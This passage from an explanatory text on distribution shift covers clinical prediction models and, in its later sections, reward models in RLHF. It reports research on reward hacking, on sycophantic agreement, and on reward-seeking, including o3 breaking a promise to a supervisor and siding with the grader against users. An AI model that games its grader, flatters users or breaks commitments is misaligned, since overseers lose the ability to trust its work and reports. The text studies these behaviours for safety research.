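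Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, do something similar with neural networks. Theirs is the ACTIR method that did well on art in the comparison with Stable Feature Boosting. It predicts the log-odds of each outcome as

g(x) + M·h(x),

where g uses stable features, h collects unstable ones, and M is a matrix of weights that differs between environments. During training, a penalty discourages dependence between the two parts among cases with the same outcome. In the target setting, the analyst adjusts only the final linear layer. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after adjusting that layer with ten labelled target cases. MAML is a general method that trains a network to adapt quickly.

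| Method | Synthetic data, before | Synthetic data, after | Coloured digits, before | Coloured digits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.0 | 11.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 74.9 | 74.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| MAML | 17.1 | 44.0 | 22.2 | 75.0 |
| ACTIR | 74.8 | 89.3 | 70.3 | 85.3 |

Invariant risk minimisation gained nothing from the labels, probably because its training had removed most of the colour information that the adjustment could have used. The ordinary network relied on colour, and 20 small adjustment steps on ten cases did not reverse how it used colour, though more labels or longer adjustment might have. The digits were also a favourable test for ACTIR, since Jiang and Veitch tuned every method on an environment where colour was misleading in 80% of images, close to the 90% in the target setting.

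ACTIR's results on real images were mixed. On tissue images from a new hospital, it scored 77.7% before seeing any labels, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training, and it gained more from a few labels than its rivals did. On sketches it scored 62.1%, below the 65.4% of ordinary training, and was still weak after adjustment. The training images were all in colour and the sketches were not, so Jiang and Veitch suspect that the training environments were too alike for the method to separate stable from unstable features.

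### Retraining only the last layer

ACTIR requires special training before deployment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, argue that ordinary training may already produce good enough features. They trained image networks in the ordinary way, then refitted only the last layer, using labelled images from both the training environments and the target setting. The resulting networks were roughly 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best methods of the time. They usually came close to the accuracy of a network with every layer trained on all the environments, but fell about 5 points short in a few environments.

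Rosenfeld and colleagues infer that a small target sample would also work well, but this experiment did not restrict the number of target labels. Their network represents each image with about two thousand numbers, so ten or twenty labels cannot determine the last layer's weights without further constraints. *Project and Probe* (2023) first uses the training data to find a few perpendicular directions that each help predict the outcome. It then uses the target labels to fit a classifier on those directions, which leaves fewer weights to determine. With few labels, this improved performance by 5% to 15% over earlier methods such as refitting the whole last layer.

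Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give evidence that networks contain the stable features even when they rely on unstable ones. They trained a network on images of birds in which the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. Its accuracy on the worst group was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. To reduce the reliance on backgrounds, they retrain the last layer on a small set of images in which bird and background are unrelated.

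Retraining on a balanced set of labelled cases reduces the weight on the background, which brings the model close to an invariant predictor. A sample from the target setting instead gives the background whatever weight is useful there, which is more accurate until the setting changes again. Even balanced retraining may leave some dependence on unstable features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data such retraining can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to misleading correlations.

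## Clinical prediction when hospital policy and practice change

Many features in medical records are unstable because they depend on what staff did as well as how ill the patients were. A blood result exists only if somebody ordered the test, and a prescription depends partly on the hospital's rules. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from blood lactate levels. Doctors order lactate tests when they suspect sepsis, so the model learns to associate the order itself with sepsis. If the hospital then starts testing more patients routinely, an order becomes weaker evidence of sepsis.

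Models that read clinical notes can also fail when a site changes how it selects patients. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng et al., 2026) describes a model that looks for mentions of substance abuse in notes from two sites, one of which deliberately selected patients likely to have such mentions. If the model learns to recognise that site's acronyms and style, it will overestimate substance abuse there once the site sends ordinary notes. In the paper's experiments, models trained in the ordinary way were vulnerable to this kind of change. Removing the correlation between site and outcome from the training data remained a strong remedy, even compared with more elaborate methods.

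### How a drug comes to predict death

Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and they should do so in every hospital. Their use is also associated with a higher risk of death, because doctors give them mainly to severely ill patients, and the strength of that association depends on treatment policy.

In a hypothetical hospital, 200 of every 1,000 patients are severely ill, but the records do not show which ones. Without the drug, 40% of the severely ill and 4% of the others die. The drug lowers each risk by a quarter, to 30% and 3%. The hospital gives it to 90% of the severely ill and 5% of the others. About 55 of the 220 treated patients then die (25%), compared with 38 of the 780 untreated ones (5%). A model fitted to these records predicts a higher risk of death for patients who receive the drug, even though the drug lowers the risk in both groups.

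Now suppose the hospital starts giving the drug to more of the patients who are less ill. The table compares the fitted model with one that ignores the drug and predicts a 9.4% risk for every patient.

| Share of less ill patients treated | Death rate among treated patients | Deaths the drug model predicts | Actual deaths | Squared error, drug model | Squared error, ignoring the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
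| 5% (training) | 25% | 94 | 94 | 0.078 | 0.085 |
| 15% | 19% | 110 | 93 | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| 50% | 11% | 166 | 90 | 0.092 | 0.082 |

After the large policy change, the model that uses the drug predicts almost twice as many deaths as occur. After the small change, it overestimates deaths by 18% but still has a lower error than the model that ignores the drug. If the hospital recorded severity, the model could separate the drug's effect from doctors' reasons for prescribing it, and most of the overestimation would disappear.

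### A deployed model and its false alarms

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients for their risk of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a version trained on 2016 records and deployed in January 2019. They applied it to each year's patients from 2016 to 2020. Among patients in the top tenth of predicted risk, the share who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. They estimate that the rise in the false positive rate over this period produced 18,288 more false alarms. They found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, and the clearest changes came with the pandemic.

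Nineteen of the model's inputs had shifted markedly, including office visits, telehealth use and hospital admissions. Kolla and colleagues retrained the model on the 2016 data without the inputs they had linked to the drift, but its performance drifted just as much.

The reported figures suggest that the share of correct alarms fell because the outcome became rarer, dropping from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. Both fell by about a fifth. Patients in the top tenth were still nearly five times as likely as the average patient to have the outcome, so the model separated high-risk patients from the rest about as well as before. If people avoid hospitals during a pandemic, the same illness leads to fewer admissions, so even a model built only on stable inputs would raise too many alarms.

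Other models have continued to rank patients well while their predicted totals became less accurate. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* applied a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data to emergency patients from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random admitted patient above a random patient who was not admitted, rose from 0.860 to 0.875. But its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Part of that increase is to be expected, since a model's errors tend to cancel out on its training data. Retraining every three or six months raised the AUROC to about 0.89.

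It is harder to find out how often clinical models degrade. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four deployed systems in one large healthcare organisation, and all four moved away from their validation performance. Their calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks, often drifted before their ranking of patients did. Missing inputs and data delays, which staff can monitor without waiting for outcomes, were more strongly associated with the decline than changes in the patient population were.

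Four systems are too few to estimate how often such systems degrade. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs, but warns that the pairs came from several fields and that the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade. For some uses there is no evidence. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, a review of models that set doses of a blood-thinning drug, found no study that had measured degradation over time.

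### The case for removing policy-dependent features

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, argue that medicine needs complete protection from changes in policy. A developer can often foresee that prescribing will differ between hospitals, but not by how much. Anchor regression gives no guarantee beyond its shift budget, which they consider inadequate where a failure could harm patients.

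One example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which the records omit, raises the risk of cancer. Doctors also prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease, so aspirin use is a sign of smoking, but how strong a sign depends on the hospital's policy. Dropping aspirin from the model does not make it stable. Aspirin relieves chest pain, so the link between pain and cancer also changes with the number of patients who take it. A model that must stay stable when the policy changes can therefore use neither feature.

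Subbaswamy and colleagues recover some of the lost information with a method they call graph surgery. It scores each diagnosis by

P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin),

and does the same for the absence of cancer. Neither factor depends on how doctors decide who gets aspirin. The model can therefore use aspirin to interpret the pain, since a patient on aspirin may feel little pain despite having cancer, but it cannot use aspirin as a sign of smoking.

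In the earlier *Counterfactual Normalization*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) instead adjust the readings by estimating what a measurement would have been without treatment, such as a patient's blood pressure without the drug that lowers it. They tested this on 27,633 patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis that affects the blood. To create a misleading link between treatment and sepsis, they removed about 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data.

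They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds rare cases with few false alarms. As intended, the adjusted model gave up some accuracy under familiar conditions and did better under new ones. It scored 0.38 on data with the same misleading link, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model, and 0.30 on data without the link, compared with 0.24. But the researchers created the shift themselves and made it large, so the test doesn't show how often a real hospital would benefit.

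Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that stability can reduce accuracy. In their simulation, least squares did better than the stable methods when prescribing stayed close to the training policy. They also tested graph surgery on the bicycle rental data that Rothenhäusler and colleagues had used, holding out one season at a time. Graph surgery had the lowest error in three of eight tests, and anchor regression had the lowest or joint lowest in the other five. Anchor regression never did worse than least squares, whereas graph surgery's error was 15% higher in its worst test. Subbaswamy and colleagues attribute anchor regression's strong results to shifts that suited its assumptions, and they still prefer full stability when the next setting could be very different.

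### The case for keeping them

Doctors and nurses notice things that no instrument records. For example, they may start measuring a patient's blood pressure more often because the patient looks worse, and a model that discards the timing of measurements loses that information.

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, measured how much such timing helps prediction and whether the benefit carries over to other hospitals. The models predicted death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. Pike scored the predictions by log loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what happened.

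The first models were trained on data from 7,762 patients at one Boston hospital. Adding the timing and frequency of measurements lowered the log loss by 0.006 for later patients at the same hospital. It gave no clear benefit across 204 other American hospitals, where the estimated change in log loss was an increase of 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.004). Adding trends in the measured values, such as falling blood pressure, lowered the log loss by about 0.014 in both settings.

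Pike then trained models on the group of many hospitals. Timing now helped both at hospitals left out of training and at Boston. The benefit at Boston remained when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients, so the variety of hospitals probably mattered more than the number of patients. A model trained on data from hospitals with many monitoring policies can learn which timing patterns are informative under all of them.

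Timing features still made the models more fragile. Losing the last 12 hours of measurements raised log loss more than losing the same number at random, by 0.032 for models with these features and by 0.007 for models without them. In another test, Pike reduced the number of measurements available, which removed the benefit of the timing features. Retraining under the same conditions restored it.

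A developer can also choose which policies to guard against. *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) uses data from several hospitals to learn a partial causal graph that shows which mechanisms may have shifted. The developer then protects the model against only the shifts most likely to cause problems. The paper tests this on predicting deaths in intensive care, where patterns of laboratory orders predict well but vary between hospitals. The table gives the median AUROC at three hospitals.

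| Model | First hospital | Second hospital | Third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protected against selected shifts | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Protected against all shifts | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Full protection gave the lowest score at every hospital. Selective protection lowered the score by 0.05 at the first hospital and raised it by only 0.01 and 0.02 at the other two. This approach is a form of partial stability that limits the kinds of shift a model must withstand, rather than their size.

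### Anchor regression in nine intensive care databases

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, by Malte Londschien, Manuel Burger and colleagues, reports the largest test so far of anchor regression, a method that needs no causal graph. The data cover about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations from nine databases on three continents.

The models had four tasks. Two were to predict whether a patient would develop circulatory failure within 8 hours or acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The others were to predict the logarithm of lactate 4 hours ahead and of creatinine 24 hours ahead. (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.)

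Six core databases came from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. Londschien and colleagues set aside three others as the most dissimilar. One covered hospitals around Chicago and had sparser records, one covered a Chinese children's hospital, and one covered patients with suspected infections at another Chinese hospital. To test a model on a core database, they trained it on the other five. To test on the three dissimilar databases, they trained on all six core databases. The anchor was the database each patient came from.

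**Anchor boosting.** A linear rule may miss interactions between clinical measurements, so they also applied the anchor penalty to boosted decision trees. Their method, anchor boosting, works as follows:

1. Predict the average outcome for everybody.
2. For each patient, take the current residual and add (γ − 1) times the average residual in that patient's database. Fit a small decision tree to these numbers.
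3. Set the values in the tree's leaves, the groups into which it sorts patients, so that together they minimise the anchor loss.
4. Add a tenth of the tree's output to the predictions, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 1,000 trees.

Suppose a patient's residual is 0.3 in a database where the average is 0.1. With γ = 5, the next tree's target for that patient is 0.3 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.7. With γ = 1, the target is 0.3, as in ordinary boosting. A high γ directs the trees towards errors that all the patients in a database share.

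The leaf values in step 3 depend on one another because the penalty links every patient in a database. When Londschien and colleagues set each leaf's value separately, the method diverged for γ of 50 or more. For yes-or-no outcomes, they replace residuals with score residuals, as in distributional anchor regression. Anchor boosting has no worst-case theorem like the one for linear models, so the evidence for it is empirical.

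Anchor boosting could lower the squared error of creatinine predictions by about 1% on four of the nine databases and about 3% on the children's hospital database. The linear method could lower it by 1% to 3% on the children's hospital, Chinese infection and Salzburg databases. For kidney injury, anchor boosting could raise the area under the precision-recall curve by about 1% on some databases and 4% on the children's hospital database. The penalty did not help on other databases and tasks.

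The researchers also converted the 1% gain into a number of patients. They trained models on growing samples from the target hospital alone and recorded how many patients such a model needed to match the outside model. The anchor penalty roughly doubled that number for boosting on the older Boston database and for the linear method on three other databases. Accuracy improves slowly as patients are added, so a small reduction in error can equal the effect of adding many patients. The 3% gain at the children's hospital was equivalent to relatively few patients, because fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the outside model.

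These are the gains at a good value of γ, which the researchers could identify because they had outcomes from the target hospitals. A hospital adopting the model would have to choose γ without such outcomes.

### Why gamma was hard to choose

Leaving out each training database in turn and keeping the γ with the lowest average error typically gave a value between 1 and 4. This was reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three dissimilar ones.

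Judging each γ by its worst database would be stricter, but it is unreliable here. The theory assumes equal noise everywhere, which would make the hospital with the largest error the one with the largest shift. In these data, errors differed between databases by much more than the anchor penalty could change them. Some tasks were harder than others, since circulatory failure followed 17.8% of the observations in one American database and 1.2% of those from the children's hospital. A γ chosen to help the worst database may therefore reflect patients whose outcomes are hard to predict instead of a large shift.

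Setting γ from prior knowledge instead is hard because, in the linear models, the best γ unexpectedly depended on the strength of a second penalty. This was a ridge or lasso penalty, or a mixture of the two. Each time Londschien and colleagues made it ten times stronger, the best γ fell about tenfold, so γ cannot be read simply as a multiple of the training shifts once the model includes another penalty. They know of no explanation, and they did not see the effect clearly in anchor boosting.

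The choice of anchor mattered less than the theory suggests. Besides the database, the other anchors tested were combinations of ward, year, insurance and type of admission, as well as individual patients and diagnosis codes. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the codes depend on the illness and break the rule that nothing in the system may influence the anchor. For lactate, the linear method could still improve predictions on the same three databases with every anchor tested. This is encouraging for hospitals without an anchor that satisfies the rule, although no theorem covers such cases.

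### Three regimes of local data

A hospital that adopts an outside model soon has patients of its own, and the best use of the outside data changes as their number grows. Londschien and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- **Very few local patients.** The outside model does best unchanged, because refitting it would mostly add noise.
- **A moderate number.** The outside model does best after refitting on local patients.
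- **Many.** A model trained only on local patients does at least as well, and the outside data add nothing.

Refitting a linear model means minimising the local error plus a penalty on the distance from the outside model's coefficients. Refitting a tree keeps the splits and moves each leaf value part of the way towards the value that fits the local patients. For example, if a leaf predicts 0.2, the value that fits the local patients is 0.4, and the old value has a weight of 0.8, then the new value is 0.24.

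On five of the six core databases, a purely local boosted-tree model needed about 1,500 to 15,000 patients, depending on the task and database, to match the unchanged outside model. Refitting the outside model remained useful until the hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients. At the children's hospital, a local model needed only about 100 patients to match the outside model at predicting lactate or creatinine. Creatinine there was typically half to two thirds of its level in the other databases, so the outside models started from a poor baseline.

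The higher crossing points are less certain because Amsterdam's database has only 8,129 patients for the circulatory failure task, and any crossing beyond that is extrapolated from a fitted curve. A large neural network that Burger and colleagues trained on intensive care data also performed as well at new hospitals as models trained on several thousand local patients, so the anchor penalty is not the only way to get this much value from outside data.

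The difficulty of choosing γ matters more the longer a model stays in the first regime. The four outcomes in this study become known within two days, so an intensive care unit can soon collect enough labels to refit. A model that predicts death within five years would stay in the first regime much longer, and its developers would have to rely on a shift budget chosen in advance.

### What past records cannot show

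All of these comparisons measure how well a model predicts what staff recorded, and the recorded outcome can differ between hospitals. The two Chinese databases contain few blood pressure readings, so Londschien and colleagues had to define the absence of circulatory failure differently there. A lower error does not show that doctors would act on the prediction or that patients would benefit if they did. Kopanitsa likewise tracked how well deployed systems performed but not patients' health.

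Past records also cannot show how hospital policy will change in response to the model. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) note in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* that an effective model may improve treatment, which gradually makes its predictions less accurate. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients who each have a 30% risk of death, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 150 of the 300 predicted deaths then occur, so the model looks badly calibrated because doctors acted on its predictions. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them, and they may no longer get the treatment.

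Something similar can happen before any model is in use. Subbaswamy and Saria describe a triage model that learned from past records that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients had died less often because they received more intensive care, and sending them home based on the model's predictions would have taken that care away.

The model's advice changes how illness leads to death, so a causal predictor built from the patients' condition would have the same problem. An anchor penalty would too, unless some training hospitals had already used the model. To learn whether patients benefit, researchers have to compare hospitals or wards that use the model with similar ones that do not. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reviews trial designs for this purpose.

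## Learned goals and reward models after deployment

A reward model is a learned model that scores an AI system's responses by predicting how people would judge them. Training the system against these scores moves it towards high-scoring responses, including those that the reward model overrates, so training comes close to searching for the reward model's mistakes. Doctors who act on a risk model also change the data it later receives, but they are not looking for its mistakes.

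### What a reward model learns

To build a reward model, a developer shows people pairs of responses to the same request and records which they prefer. The developer then fits a model that gives each response a score. In the usual form, the probability that people prefer the first response is

1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. A response that leads by 1 should win 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 should win 88%.

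In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the system being trained, called the policy, generates responses. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce the kinds of response that scored well.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) divide the features of a response into causal ones, such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. They assume that the link between causal features and quality would stay the same if the raters or the system writing the responses changed, while the link between spurious features and quality might not. This is the earlier distinction between stable and unstable features. Agreement with the user is another unstable feature. If raters tend to favour responses that confirm what the user said, the policy can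 learn to agree at the expense of accuracy (*Beyond Reward Hacking*, 2025).

### A shift that grows with training

In the illness example, let Y now be the quality of a response, X1 a stable sign of quality, and X2 the response's length on a suitable scale. The reward model predicts X1 + w(X2 − X1). If the policy learns to pad its responses, so that X2 rises by t and Y stays the same, the predicted reward rises by wt while the true reward doesn't change. With the ordinary weight of 1/2, a t of 4 adds 2 points to the predicted reward. A laboratory's calibration drifts for reasons unrelated to the model's predictions, but here every increase in t raises the predicted reward, so t keeps growing for as long as training continues.

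*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes an early experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023. They optimised against an imperfect reward model and measured the results with a stronger "gold-standard" one. As they optimised further, the gold-standard score eventually fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score from the imperfect model.

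Developers usually limit the shift by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy, the one it had when training began. The divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting policy.

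This illustration, made for this text, treats that divergence as a shift budget. If the noise in X2 is normal with variance 1, shifting it by t gives a divergence of t²/2, so a budget of k allows t² up to 2k. At k = 1, t² can reach 2, and above that value discarding X2 beats the ordinary predictor. The best weight on X2 for that budget is 1/4. A divergence of 1 is not much, since best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.96 for six responses and 2.5 for 32.

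When a developer fixes β instead of k, a smaller weight also reduces the shift. Padding by t adds wt to the reward but incurs a penalty of βt²/2, so the policy does best at t = w/β. Halving w therefore halves the shift and cuts the overstatement wt to a quarter. In a hospital, by contrast, the laboratory's drift doesn't shrink when the test is given less weight.

**Other features can change too.** The illustration assumes that the policy changes only X2, but a policy can also write better responses. Suppose that raising any of the three noise terms, N1, N_Y and N2, by the same amount increases divergence equally. The optimal policy then raises them in proportion to their effects on the predicted reward, which are 1, w and w. Only N1 and N_Y improve quality. At k = 1 the results are as follows.

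| Weight on X2 | Rise in predicted reward | Rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (ordinary predictor) | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1/4 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 0 (X2 discarded) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Now the ordinary predictor is best, and discarding X2 gives up 18% of the gain. The policy has made high-scoring responses more common without changing how good a response with given features is likely to be. One predictor is then best everywhere, as Nastl and Hardt noted for tabular data. Optimisation therefore does harm only if something else goes wrong. For example, the policy may start padding its responses, which breaks the link between length and quality, or the reward model's estimates may be wrong for unusual responses.

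*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the second problem. The reward model learns from the starting policy's responses, so it can be least accurate on the responses the policy moves towards. The paper shows that even unlimited data from the starting policy may not lead to an optimal policy. The proposed method refits the reward model as training proceeds, giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy would be more likely to write. Without any new data, this reached a higher final reward than standard training. But reweighting cannot supply information about responses unlike any in the old comparisons.

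The budget also fails if rare responses have huge errors. Suppose one response in a million scores 1,000 points too high. Raising its share to one in a hundred adds 10 to the average predicted reward, with a divergence of only 0.08. The same divergence would let the mean of a normally distributed feature move by just 0.4 standard deviations. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies score arbitrarily well despite the divergence penalty but have hardly better true quality than the starting policy. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the optimal policy under the penalty does improve true quality.

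### Reward models that discount length and style

Srivastava and colleagues try to remove unstable features without listing them. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to identify the qualities that matter for a question and rewrite answers so that one of those qualities gets better or worse. The reward model trains on these pairs, with the better version marked as preferred. It also trains on pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and marked as ties. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so the reward model learns not to score them differently for length or style.

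The table shows the percentage of the time that each reward model picks the better response. All the reward models are built on the same 9-billion-parameter language model. The transformed test changes the wording or adds irrelevant text but keeps the meaning the same. RRM is an earlier method that also adds comparisons meant to weaken spurious cues.

| Method | Ordinary test, all questions | Ordinary test, chat questions | Transformed test |
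|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.6 | 98.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 96.9 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 85.2 | 97.2 | 67.9 |

Crome was more accurate on both tests, so robustness did not lower average accuracy. It was slightly less accurate on chat questions, and this loss recurred in another set of experiments with three base models and two types of reward model. In all six comparisons, Crome was 0.3 to 1.5 points less accurate than standard training on chat questions, but its average accuracy was 5 to 17 points higher.

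Crome also adds many new examples of what makes an answer good, so these gains do not show that a model can discard unstable features without losing accuracy. The ties did contribute, since a version without them did worse than every version that had them, but different kinds of tie worked best on the ordinary and transformed tests. Crome also remained far from invariant. Its accuracy was 17 points lower on the transformed test than on the ordinary one, compared with a drop of 21 points for standard training.

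Srivastava and colleagues then used the reward models for best-of-n sampling, with GPT-4 judging the chosen responses. With four candidates, Crome's choice beat that of the model with standard training in 28% of comparisons and lost in 14%. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. The margin grew mostly because there were fewer ties. Crome won about two thirds of the decided comparisons at every number of candidates tested. This is good evidence that Crome is a better reward model, but weaker evidence that its advantage increases with optimisation.

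Other researchers have focused on length, where it is hard to decide how much of its influence on the reward to remove. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) lowered the correlation between score and length to 0.468, the lowest of the methods it compared. It reports that policies trained with length-debiased reward models did not lose reasoning ability or knowledge. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separated causal from non-causal information inside the reward model. On math problems, the model's average score varied little with answer length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups.

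Longer answers may be better on average, so a good reward model may score them higher on average. *One Bias After Another* (2026) requires only that length not affect the score when correctness is held fixed. Its tests on school mathematics compare short and long versions of right and wrong answers. An older reward model favoured long answers, but some leading newer ones had overcorrected and penalised them. Removing the direction that tracked length from the models' internal representations closed the score gaps between short and long answers without reducing baseline accuracy.

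Cruder corrections can do harm. *CoLD* (2025), which studies reward models that score the steps of a mathematical solution, found that a length penalty alone shortened solutions without improving their accuracy, and could reduce it. The penalty may remove useful steps along with redundant ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relationship between length and bias rather than assuming it is linear, and reports improvements on several benchmarks.

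*Beyond Reward Hacking* studied agreement with the user by planting a cue. A set of 1,727 partly synthetic examples linked preferred responses to the phrase "Yes, you are right." The researchers then counted how often trained policies used the phrase. Two versions of a penalty on the reward model's dependence on the cue made it less common. This was a favourable case for full invariance because the researchers knew the cue in advance and it carried no information about quality.

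Unlabelled examples from a new domain can also help a reward model work in that domain. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested this on the task of picking the odd one out among five foods. If the other four are always fruit in training, the rule "pick the one that isn't a fruit" always works there, but it fails when the other four are vegetables. A reward model trained only on the original category often did no better than chance on a new one. Adding unlabelled examples from the new category led the model to learn the correct rule.

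Some researchers set an explicit limit on the shift. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies distributionally robust optimisation to RLHF, partly because human preferences may drift. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) surveys related methods that measure distance from the training data in other ways, such as how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Whichever measure is used, someone has to decide how far to assume the policy or the raters will move.

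### When a cue becomes the goal

Even with an accurate reward, a policy can learn to competently pursue something that merely accompanied the goal in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward.

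Varied environments can expose this kind of mistake. If the coin's position changes between levels, running right no longer reliably earns the reward, but collecting the coin still does. This is the argument for invariance, applied to goals instead of features.

The argument breaks down when the cue is the grader, the automated process that assigns reward. Satisfying the grader earns reward in every training environment, whereas doing what the developer intended earns reward only if the grader detects it, so only satisfying the grader has a stable relationship with reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on what it believes the grader rewards, and they warn that training on a wider range of tasks may not remove this tendency. A skilled reward-seeker can score as well as a model that follows its developers' intentions, so training has no way to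 penalise it.

The two kinds of model behave differently only when the grader and the developer appear to want different things. Højmark and colleagues create such conflicts as follows:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite. Write a second set with the preferences swapped.
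2. Train one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and measure how much more often the model uses a style when the grader is the one that prefers it.

Including the second authority matters. Without it, a model might adopt the grader's style because it inferred that users would like it too.

They applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law at later stages. This increase was clear on two of their four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the balance changed comparatively little.

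Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

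The gap widened from 16 to 78 points, and a test involving falsified reports showed a similar pattern. The late-stage rate of 87% was close to the rate before the model trained on any documents, so the documents did not create the dishonesty. The late model kept its promises mainly when the grader appeared to reward honesty.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of an open model, each to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but for the version trained to please users, it slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one style choice, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

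In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 results on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the same effect. Reward-seeking may depend on the amount or type of training, which differed between the two models, so the o3 results should not be taken as a rate for models in general.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

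*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to let researchers test arguments about these changes, since those arguments have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from population genetics, in which the change in a trait's average equals its covariance with reproductive success. For a policy, a response's reproductive success is how much more common training makes it. If 20% of responses contain an apology and a training step makes these responses 1.5 times as common, the share rises to 30%, whether the apologies earned the reward or only accompanied something that did. In the paper's simulation,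 traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated ones became less common, although the reward function stayed the same.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning helped predict how common it would be afterwards, although its prevalence could change dramatically. Predictions were more accurate when they also used the behaviour's reward advantage over the alternatives.

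The variety of training environments can affect which strategy a model learns, as a calculation made for this report illustrates. Suppose each environment has a local rule that earns high reward only there, while reward-seeking works equally well everywhere but starts out 1,000 times less common than each local rule. Suppose also that training multiplies a strategy's odds by e^10 if every update favours it. With one environment, both strategies gain equally and the local rule stays ahead. With four environments, each local rule gets a quarter of the updates, so its odds grow by a factor of only e^2.5, while those of reward-seeking still grow by e^10. Reward-seeking therefore gains on each local rule by a factor of e^7.5, or about 1,800, which is enough to overtake it.

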